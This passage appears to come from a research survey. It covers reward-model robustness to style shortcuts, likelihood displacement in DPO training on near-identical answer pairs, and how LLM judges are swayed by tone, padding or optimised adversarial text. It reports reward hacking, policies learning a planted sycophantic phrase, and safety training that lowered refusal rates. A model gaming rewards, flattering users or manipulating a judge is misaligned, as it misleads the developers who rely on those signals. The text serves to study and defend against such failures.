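| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% |

As the number of answers rises, Crome's lead grows from 14 to 23 points because ties become rarer, probably since two reward models choosing among 32 answers seldom pick the same one. Excluding ties, Crome wins 66% to 67% of comparisons in every row, so the growing lead is not evidence of growing resistance to reward hacking.

Answers became less safe when the reward model had more of them to choose from, and Crome reduced this effect but didn't prevent it. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, 32.8% of harmful requests received a harmful answer when the ordinary reward model chose between 2 answers, and 42.1% did when it chose among 32. With Crome, the share rose from 32.2% to 39.4%.

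### Using edits to weight the training data

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited answers in a more limited way. It edits the preferred answer in each pair with fixed rules, not a language model. The rules remove Markdown and filler, shorten redundant text, and replace confident or flattering phrases with neutral ones. They are stricter for mathematics, where an edit must keep every number and at least 85% of the tokens.

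DynaCF uses the edited answers only to measure how much the reward model currently depends on presentation, not as training examples. Suppose the preferred answer leads the rejected one by 0.9 points. Removing its Markdown reduces the lead to 0.5, and trimming it instead reduces the lead to 0.7. The average change is 0.3, so DynaCF gives this pair a weight of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in the next training step. If removing the Markdown had put the preferred answer 0.1 points behind, the average change would be 0.6, with an extra penalty for the reversed ranking. The weight would then be below 0.4, though DynaCF never sets a weight below 0.1.

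The weights improved the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on *RM-Bench* only when the researchers recalculated them throughout training. The model averaged 69.0 with ordinary training, 66.4 with weights calculated once beforehand, and 73.1 with recalculated weights. Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model hasn't acquired any shortcuts at the start of training, so early measurements pick out the wrong pairs. The extra scoring added about 12% overhead to training.

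| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 |

Most of the improvement is on the hard comparisons, as expected if the method reduces the influence of style, but the larger model is still only slightly better than chance on them. It also gained much less than the smaller model on other tests, improving by 0.1 points on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

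DynaCF and Crome disagree about whether to train on edited answers. When Liu and colleagues added a loss on DynaCF's edited pairs, the average on *RM-Bench* fell from 73.1 to 72.6, and to 71.8 when they gave that loss more weight. This doesn't contradict Crome's results, because the two methods edit answers differently. A DynaCF edit removes decoration from the preferred answer and keeps the label, so the new pair adds little to the old one, whereas a Crome edit changes the answer's quality and creates a new label. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same model and data, and RewardBench is the only benchmark on which both have published results.

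A weakness of DynaCF is that it measures changes in points of reward, while Bradley–Terry training tends to widen the gaps between scores as it continues. The same edit could therefore cause a larger change late in training only because all the gaps have grown, and DynaCF would then give less weight to pairs that the model has learned well.

### Who decides what counts?

In an example from Crome's paper, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. Gemini lists accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the qualities that matter. One of the resulting pairs contains the original answer and a copy without the table layout, and the reward model learns to prefer the original. DynaCF's rules always treat formatting as presentation, so a large drop in reward after removing it counts as evidence of a shortcut. Crome is right for this request because the user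 asked for a table, but DynaCF's rule is probably closer to right for most questions about history or cooking.

Crome needs no list of irrelevant attributes, which Srivastava and colleagues present as an advantage. But omitting a quality from Crome's list of qualities can have much the same effect as listing it as irrelevant. If people care about tact and Gemini leaves it off the list, none of the new quality pairs will reward tact, and the ties may teach the reward model to ignore it.

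Some researchers name the unwanted attribute instead. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoid edited answers because they think it is very hard to write a version of an answer that is half as long but otherwise the same. They group the existing answers by an attribute such as length, and penalise the reward model during training if the groups receive different distributions of reward. This runs into the problem from the beginning of this section. If 80% of the long answers are correct and 40% of the short ones are, a reward model that rewards only correctness will give the groups different rewards, and the penalty will push it away from the right behaviour. A second version of the method reduces this problem by comparing the groups separately among preferred answers and among rejected ones.

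Any list that researchers draw up in advance may also miss failures peculiar to one reward model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, make this objection and use the reward model to search for its own failures. They start with a model trained to write good answers. At each step they choose, from its most likely next tokens, one that lowers the reward, which tends to produce a good answer with a bad score. To find bad answers with good scores, they use a model trained on flipped preferences and choose tokens that raise the reward. They then add the failures to the training data with the correct labels.

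This search can find shortcuts that nobody had thought of, but it loses the main benefit of a minimal pair. The new answers differ from the old ones in many ways, so a failure shows that the reward model is wrong without identifying which attribute caused the error. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge this and say that finding the reasons would take a separate analysis.

### What the editor adds

One edit in Crome's global warming example also went wrong. Gemini was supposed to make the preferred answer less clear, but it deleted the sentence explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat, along with an example about clearing forests. The remaining text is just as easy to read but explains less. The pair therefore trains the reward model to prefer completeness, although it is labeled as a clarity pair and passed Gemini's own check.

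Mislabelling one quality as another may do little harm, since both should raise the reward. Gemini's stylistic habits are a bigger risk. If its rewrites always have a certain polish and usually win, the reward model will learn to reward the polish. Crome has some protection against this, because an edited answer wins when Gemini has improved a rejected answer and loses when Gemini has damaged a preferred one. If the training data contains equal numbers of both, Gemini's style wins as often as it loses, so its effect cancels on average. However, Crome also filters the pairs with an earlier reward model, which could upset the balance, and the paper doesn't report how many of each kind remain.

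The choice of editor affects the results. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the open model Gemma-3-27B, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 on reWordBench. They read this as evidence that the method works even with a weaker editor, though more than half of the lead on reWordBench depended on the stronger one.

Crome's theoretical argument shows that a reward model trained on edited answers can recover the true value of each quality even when there are very many irrelevant attributes. But the argument assumes perfect edits, in which no irrelevant attribute changes along with the quality, so it doesn't cover the problems above. Crome needs the ties because real edits can change irrelevant attributes too.

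### From benchmarks to trained policies

A reward model that picks among 32 answers is tested only on what an existing model would write anyway. Training a policy is a harder test, because the policy can move towards unusual answers that no editor has produced. Srivastava and colleagues didn't train a policy with Crome's rewards, and Liu and colleagues report only benchmark scores. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how an attribute's effect on reward translates into a policy's behaviour.

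*RM-Bench* reports a strong correlation between a reward model's score on the benchmark and the quality of the policies trained with it through reinforcement learning. This helps developers choose between existing reward models. The correlation is weaker evidence about a reward model trained on edits resembling the benchmark's, because that training could raise its score without making it better at judging other answers.

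Two of the other studies did train policies. Wang and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of their training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. With an ordinary reward model, the resulting policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of the test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the version that treats preferred and rejected answers separately reduced it to 19.8%. Removing an attribute's influence on the reward can therefore change a policy a great deal, at least when the attribute is a fixed phrase the researchers planted.

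The same penalty had mixed results in training policies to classify reviews. On film reviews that mention comedy, the separate version cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.4%, while the simpler version raised it to 89.5%. On restaurant reviews, both versions improved accuracy by more than 20 points.

Pathmanathan and Huang trained policies on a set of safety preferences, using the reward model they had corrected with its own failures. These policies wrote slightly less harmful answers than policies trained with the original reward model, and the text was just as readable. Yet the corrected reward model ranked 67.0% of ordinary test pairs correctly, compared with 68.8% for the original. With only 512 test pairs, that difference could be chance, but a developer who used it to choose between the reward models would have picked the one that led to slightly more harmful answers.

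## What happens when a model is trained on near-identical answers?

Crome used edited answers to train a reward model. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the policy on pairs of answers directly. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. When the answers in a pair are nearly identical, DPO can make the model less likely to produce the preferred one.

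### From rewards to probabilities

DPO starts from the usual trade-off between the reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model, called the reference model. Let π(*y*) be the probability that the policy gives to an answer *y*, and π_ref(*y*) the probability that the reference model gives to it. The best policy under this trade-off is

π(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

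*r*(*y*) = β log[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] + β log *Z*

*Z* is impractical to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But β log *Z* is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. If *y*⁺ is the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one, the DPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β log[π(*y*⁺)/π_ref(*y*⁺)] − β log[π(*y*⁻)/π_ref(*y*⁻)])

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO worked at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model. It is still in use. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes DPO training on more than 100,000 pairs.

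The loss depends only on how much the preferred answer has gained on the rejected one. With β = 0.1, these changes in log-probability give the following losses:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +10 | −10 | 20 | 0.13 |
| −10 | −30 | 20 | 0.13 |
| −40 | −60 | 20 | 0.13 |

In the third row, the preferred answer has become about 22,000 times less probable, yet the loss is as low as in the second row. A reward model could lower both scores in this way without harm, but a policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so the probability that both answers lose must go to other answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed in experiments that probability moves to answers outside the training data.

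### Before and after the first difference

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) explains this with two answers that differ by one word. The preferred answer is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected one has "negative" instead of "positive". The words "It has a" follow the same text in both answers, so they contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel, which means learning starts at "positive".

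The words after "positive" are also shared, but their updates don't cancel exactly because the text before them differs. Suppose the policy gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.8 after "negative". DPO pushes the word up in the first answer with a strength of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and down in the second with a strength of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The two contexts are so similar that both pushes change much the same parameters, so the stronger downward push tends to win in both. Yuan and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model, assuming that the shared ending is at least as predictable after the right word as after the wrong one. One training step then leaves the probability of the opening unchanged, raises that of the right word and tends to lower that of every shared word after it.

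In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. The right answer became more probable when the whole answers were "Positive" and "Negative". It became less probable when they were "Positive sentiment" and "Negative sentiment", and its probability fell further when the answers ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

There is also a general condition. Let *g*⁺ be the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the preferred answer more probable, and *g*⁻ the same for the rejected answer. After a small training step,

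change in log π(*y*⁺) ≈ *C* · (|*g*⁺|² − *g*⁺·*g*⁻)

where *C* is positive. If the two directions are unrelated, the second term is zero and the preferred answer gains. If they overlap so much that *g*⁺·*g*⁻ exceeds |*g*⁺|², it loses.

### A light revision by a stronger model

There is also a good argument for near-identical pairs. Two ordinary answers differ in many ways unrelated to the preference, and DPO can lower its loss by exploiting any of them. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called CLAIR, in which the policy writes an answer and a stronger model revises it lightly. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one.

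The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reviser was GPT-4 Turbo. In one example, Llama counts two Parisian restaurants in a table that lists three, and GPT-4 Turbo corrects the number. GPT-4 Turbo also makes an off-target change by adding a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital".

The researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts. They measured how similar two answers were by the share of their combined tokens that appear in both, and by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other.

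| Dataset | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Better of two Llama answers | The other Llama answer | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Better of two answers by other models | The other answer | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 |

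CLAIR's pairs are the most similar on both measures, but the answers in a pair still differ by an average of 1,108 edits, far more than it takes to change 1987 to 1887. They are only slightly more alike than two answers Llama wrote independently.

### A 9/10 model and an 8/10 answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also changed the loss. Suppose the preferred answers in a dataset rate 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, while the policy already writes answers that rate 9. Making the preferred answers more likely would then make the policy worse. This can easily happen in practice, because about 80% of the preferred answers in the popular UltraFeedback dataset came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

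A comparison can't show whether either answer is good enough, so the developer has to supply that information. Anchored preference optimization (APO) does this by fixing the direction in which each answer should move relative to the reference model. Write *r*⁺ for β log[π(*y*⁺)/π_ref(*y*⁺)] and *r*⁻ for the same quantity for the rejected answer. Both are zero at the start of training. The two main versions are

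APO-zero loss = −σ(*r*⁺) + σ(*r*⁻)

APO-down loss = σ(*r*⁺) − σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻)

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits preferred answers that are better than the policy's own. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected answer's more, which suits the 9/10 model. DPO's loss is 0.13 in all of the last three rows of the earlier table, while APO-zero's is −0.46, −0.22 and −0.02, with the lowest loss in the row where the preferred answer became more likely.

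The next table shows how many points each combination added to Llama's score of 41.45% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is for the best of 18 saved versions of the model.

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
| On-policy judge | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

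CLAIR with APO-zero gained the most, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. This gain can't be explained just by GPT-4 Turbo having written the preferred answers, although *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that their quality matters most. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the preferred answers in the Stronger Preferred dataset, but without revising Llama's, and all three methods made Llama worse when they used that dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same preferred answers, without any rejected ones, gained 2.45 points, so the answers were useful and the damage came from contrasting them with answers that differed in too many ways.

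CLAIR's advantage over on-policy pairs, which are two answers from the same model, is less certain. The researchers used the benchmark itself to pick the best version of each model. On a later edition of the benchmark, CLAIR's best gain was 5.95 points, against 5.35 for the on-policy pairs. On AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, the on-policy pairs did better, with 7.63 points against 5.08. With plain DPO, CLAIR's pairs did much worse than the on-policy pairs on the first edition and about equally well on the second. Lightly revised pairs therefore seem to need a training objective that suits them.

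### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

Training can make a model less likely to give the preferred answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and studies where the lost probability goes. The displacement is benign if the probability goes to answers that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When the researchers trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also reduced the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but that case was benign because variants such as "yes" in lower case took its place.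 (These figures are averages over ten prompts of the largest fall during training.)

The shared ending can't explain this, because a one-token answer has no ending. The cause lies in how a model scores tokens. It has a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, multiplies that list by its final activations, number by number, and adds up the products. Training on a pair of one-token answers moves the activations in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's. Here is an invented example with two numbers per token:

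| Token | Negative meaning | Everyday tone | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| "Never" | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| "Yes" | −3 | 1 | +4 |

Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1). Moving the activations by that amount changes the score of "No" by 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2. The same calculation gives −4 for "Never" and +4 for "Yes". "No" has gained 2 points on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained 6 points on "No". Most of the negative meaning cancels because both tokens have it. "No" is less negative than "Never", so the remaining difference points away from negative meaning and favors "Yes", which is less negative still.

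For longer answers, the activations themselves also matter. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

CHES = *H*⁺·*H*⁻ − |*H*⁺|²

*H*⁺ is the sum of the model's final activations just before each token of the preferred answer, and *H*⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The formula resembles the condition from Yuan and colleagues with its sign reversed, so a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. Two identical answers score zero, and answers with very different activations usually score well below zero. A long rejected answer can push the score above zero, so the researchers also use a version that corrects for length.

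To test the measure, they trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. The higher the scores in a group, the more the probability of the preferred answers fell, and on UltraFeedback this held without exception. The number of edits between the answers, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as a warning sign earlier in 2024, did not predict the fall. But UltraFeedback consists mostly of ordinary pairs, so this is weak evidence about pairs that differ by one word.

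### Teaching a model to refuse

The most worrying result comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chat models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than a harmful answer. The models were already fairly cautious, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. In those cases, a reward model picked the better refusal.

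After DPO training on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the requests, down from 74.4%. Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. These rates are for the requests used in training, but the researchers saw similar drops on new ones. A pair of refusals contains no information about whether to refuse, but training on it makes one of the refusals less likely, and that seems to have made refusing in general less likely. Training separately on pairs of harmful answers also lowered the refusal rate.

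Pairs with two answers of the same kind had higher CHES scores than pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, training raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

### Similar words or similar activations?

These two lines of work agree more than their advice suggests. Plain DPO did badly on CLAIR's pairs in the first benchmark, and the training curves may explain why. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that DPO behaved at first like APO-zero and then like APO-down, which lowers the probability of the preferred answer. That is the wrong direction when that answer is a stronger model's improvement on the original. CLAIR therefore succeeded with an objective designed to counter the displacement that Razin and colleagues describe.

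The papers also measure similarity differently. "No" and "Never" are different tokens, and two refusals can share few words, but the model may represent each pair almost identically. A revised answer can share many words with the original and still differ clearly in the model's activations if the correction changes what the answer says. Neither paper reports CHES scores for CLAIR's pairs, so this explanation is plausible but untested. It also offers little reassurance about true minimal pairs, because changing one digit in four paragraphs leaves both the words and most of the activations almost the same.

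Training on other pairs can also make a pair's preferred answer less likely. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on a single pair. The preferred answer became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated answers hardly changed. When they trained on many pairs together, many of the preferred answers became less likely, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between answers. Checking each pair in isolation may therefore miss some of the displacement.

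### Which remedies hold up?

Filtering out similar pairs worked for refusals, but it throws away a lot of data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against filtering. Its method, MixDPO, keeps the difficult pairs and introduces them gradually during training. On UltraFeedback, MixDPO beat two methods that protect the preferred answer with an extra term in the loss. Those tests measured general answer quality, where displacement may often be benign, so they don't show that it is safe to keep pairs in which both answers are refusals.

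The extra term works as intended on ordinary pairs. In experiments on summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that all four methods with such a term raised the probability of preferred answers. Adding a term also prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments, although filtering raised the refusal rate more.

Near-identical answers are a harder test. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained six models to turn text into structured records, using rejected records that differed from the correct ones in a single label, link or entry. On clinical messages, plain DPO lowered the main labelling score of four of the six models, by up to 5.1 points. DPOP, which adds a term to protect the preferred answer as a whole, also lowered the score of four. The paper's own method, which adds a penalty only at tokens in the correct record that the model currently gives a low probability,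 raised the score of all six models by 1.3 to 6.6 points. When two answers share nearly everything, protecting the whole answer apparently directs too much of the training effort at tokens that didn't need protecting.

Another option is to weaken the push against the rejected answer. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) do this in *DPO-Shift* by multiplying the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number slightly below 1. They found pairs in UltraFeedback that leave almost nothing to learn, including one in which both answers are "Female." Their method raises the probability of preferred answers when the two answers' gradients overlap, as they did in 71.4% of the test pairs. It also narrows the gap between preferred and rejected answers, so the multiplier has to stay close to 1.

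*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) calculates, for each token in the rejected answer, whether lowering its probability would also lower the probability of the preferred answer, or of preferred answers in general, and reduces the penalty where it would. Comparing the words in the two answers isn't enough to identify these tokens. In the paper's example, a "2" that is wrong in the rejected calculation also appears in the correct one, so word matching would reduce the penalty on the error.

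They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. At the usual β of 0.1, the average score on 11 benchmarks was 39.86 before training, 41.02 after DPO and 41.99 with the new weights. The difference was much larger at a β of 0.002, which lets the model move further from the reference model. DPO lost almost all of its performance at that setting, while the weighted version reached 47.82. By the paper's formula, every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73, so the method also roughly halves the total penalty on rejected answers. This reduction doesn't fully explain the improvement, because uniform or random weights with the same average did worse. The benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, code and factual questions, so they don't show whether the method would prevent a fall in refusals.

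Sometimes a developer can cut out the shared text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this for agents that operate websites. If two attempts reach the same page and one then sets a field to "High", as instructed, while the other sets it to "Low", the training pair should contain only those two actions, with the page and the goal in the prompt. This also removes everything that happened afterwards, including the kind of shared ending that lowered the probability of the right answer in the tweet experiment. The method requires two attempts that reached the same state, and it can't fix a pair like "No" and "Never", which is already as short as possible.

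For refusals, the remedy may be to choose a better contrast. Index SLM's developers first considered pairing human-written refusals with their model's ordinary answers, but instead had the model write the refusals too, using a system prompt that told it to refuse. Both answers then come from the same model, so they should differ less in style, though one is a refusal and the other is the model's ordinary answer.

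## Is a judge easier to mislead when it compares or when it scores?

Developers often use an LLM judge to decide which answer in a training pair is better. They also use LLM judges to rank finished models and to pick the best of several answers. The judge can score each answer separately or compare two directly. With either method, an answer may win because of its tone or layout, and how often that happens depends partly on the method.

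### Rewriting the losing answer

In their rewriting experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used two small models (Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B) and two large ones (Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B) as judges. For comparisons, they ran each judge on both orders of the answers and combined the results. For absolute scoring, the judge rated one answer from 1 to 7.

One of the two datasets was MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each answered by six chatbots from 2023. OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote each losing answer in one of three styles. In one example, a chatbot had to work out how many people boarded a bus at the terminal and said 15, though the right answer is 38. The assertive rewrite reads, "It is indisputable that 15 people boarded the bus at the terminal."

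The table shows how often the rewritten answer overtook its rival, averaged over the four judges. Prolixity here means dense, academic wording.

| Distractor feature | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Prolixity | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The size of the judge made little difference. Each judge's average was between 32% and 38% when comparing and between 8% and 11% when scoring. The experiment had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some of the changes may come from rewording rather than from tone. But both methods used the same rewrites, so rewording doesn't explain the gap between them.

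Tripathi and colleagues then checked whether a developer could use such rewrites to move a chatbot up a leaderboard. They ranked the six chatbots with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive and ranked all six again. The three climbed sharply when Llama 3.3 70B compared answers, but the ranking changed less when it scored them. However, the ranking from scores doesn't seem to have been very accurate to begin with, since it had put GPT-4, the strongest of the six, among the bottom three.

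### Is the scoring judge robust or only coarse?

The same judges nearly always tied when they scored equally good answers. A judge that ties so often is hard to distract, but it may also be hard to impress. Suppose a confident tone raises the judge's impression of an answer by 0.2 points. If impressions are spread evenly between whole numbers, rounding to the nearest whole number lets only one in five of these increases reach the score. A real improvement worth 0.2 points would disappear just as often. (Tripathi and colleagues calculated each score as an average weighted by the judge's probabilities. Such averages are almost never exactly equal, so the high tie rate suggests that they rounded before counting ties.)

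The researchers used their other dataset to test whether the judges also missed real differences. It has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program can check. GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three instructions and others that broke one, two or all three. The researchers then made the answers that broke instructions more assertive. The two large judges became much less accurate when comparing, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions, but were about as accurate as before when scoring. A judgment counted as accurate only if it put the answer that followed every instruction strictly ahead, so a judge that gave everything a 5 would have failed. Coarse scores therefore can't fully explain why the judges were harder to mislead when scoring.

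But breaking one of three instructions is a large fault when the judge assesses only whether the answer follows them, so the result is weak evidence about faults as small as a wrong year in four paragraphs. One of the paper's own examples contains such a small fault. The prompt asks whether the Arctic is cold for most of the year and forbids the words "yes" and "no". The assertive rewrite breaks that rule by calling the Arctic "no place for the faint of heart". The paper presents the rewrite as equal to the original, but a judge that gave both the same score would have missed a real error.

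### Why optimised text had the opposite effect

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) found that text optimised to fool LLM judges worked much better against absolute scoring than against comparison.

This can be consistent with the results on tone, because the two exploits differ in strength. A confident tone gives an answer a small advantage, which is enough to decide a close comparison but often too small to change a score on a seven-point scale. Optimised text can change a score by several points, which is too much for rounding to remove. Comparing may also make a judge harder to mislead with optimised text, because the text has to beat whatever answer is beside it, in either position, rather than just push one number towards the top of the scale. Neither paper tested this explanation by trying both kinds of exploit on the same judges.

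The choice of method should therefore depend on who writes the answers. Scoring seems safer when the main concern is that some chatbots sound more confident than others, and comparison seems safer when a writer may be trying to mislead the judge.

### What has changed in newer judges?

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five LLM judges from 2026, two older ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), and eight typed decision models. Typed decision models are a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. A typical LLM judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much to run as a typed decision model.

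A judge may change its verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt again, so a changed verdict isn't always evidence of bias. Lukassen and colleagues corrected for this:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by repetition

If an edit changes 15 of 100 verdicts and repetition alone changes 9, the excess is 6 in 100.

Swapping the two answers had an excess of 37 in 100 for one older judge and 21 for the other, but at most 6 for the judges from 2026. Emotional language and invented citations affected the new judges at least as much as the old ones. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Some of that drop may be justified, because the answers differed in clarity and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear.

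In the earlier experiment, Tripathi and colleagues always added the distractor feature to the losing answer, so a judge that disliked confident answers would have looked perfectly robust. Lukassen and colleagues added invented citations to the worse answer in some tests and to the better answer in others. The accuracy of a typical decision model rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had the citations and fell to 41% when the better answer had them, because the model avoided answers with these citations. The direction of a bias can also change between model generations. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, while all five of the 2026 LLM judges tended to switch away from a better answer once it was padded.

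A judge's output format can matter even when the underlying model is the same. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, the LLM judge Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 6 in 100, while two decision models built from it had excesses of 26 and 27 in 100.

Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons, so their results don't show whether scoring still protects current judges from a persuasive tone. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested both methods with models that judge speech. When comparing, the models chose the speech with richer content 57% to 85% of the time, but when scoring each speech separately, they showed no consistent preference for it. Richer content may be a real merit, though, so comparison could reveal a useful difference as well as a bias.

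It is also hard to remove a bias after collecting the verdicts. If a judge nearly always picks the more elaborate of two answers, the elaborate answers may be better, or the judge may be biased toward elaboration. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that comparisons alone can't separate these explanations, so any correction needs an extra assumption or outside evidence of quality. The paper also tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for long answers in cheap models and none in the leading ones.

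### The cost of coarse scores

Ties are harmless when two answers are equally good, but otherwise they make it harder for a developer to pick the best of several answers, a task known as *best-of-N selection*. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs tied, compared with 16% in the reference labels, which stand in for the true quality of the answers.

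If the top answers tie, the developer has to choose among them at random. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first. If a judge gives all four the same score, the developer gets an average quality of 0.74, the same as with no judge. In Landesberg's experiment, selecting by GPT-5's scores found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random choice.

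The usual check, which correlates scores with reference labels across the whole dataset, wouldn't have revealed this, because the result was 0.47, which looks reasonable. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. About three-quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts. Like the shared influence in the earlier worked example, that variation doesn't help in choosing between two answers to one prompt.

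Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both ways.

| | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Share of possible improvement captured | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the scores tied although one answer had a better reference label. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those pairs directly, it nearly always chose a winner and was right 78.5% of the time. In most of these ties, then, the judge could detect a difference that its scores didn't show. The 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, so the overall figures are somewhat inflated.

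Comparing lost its advantage in a smaller test. With four answers to each prompt, Landesberg had the judge either score all four or make all six possible comparisons. GPT-4.1 mini captured 26.2% of the possible improvement by scoring and 12.3% by comparing. GPT-5 captured 79.8% by scoring and 68.6% by comparing. Comparing also used more than twice as many tokens. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, and GPT-5's result is so far above the 21% in the main experiment that the conditions must have differed in some important way. The results are still a reason not to assume that a gain on pairs will carry over to larger sets.

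*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that comparison appeared to beat scoring at judging academic papers. The advantage came from where the scores fell on the scale, not from a better ordering of the papers, and recalibrating the scores removed it.

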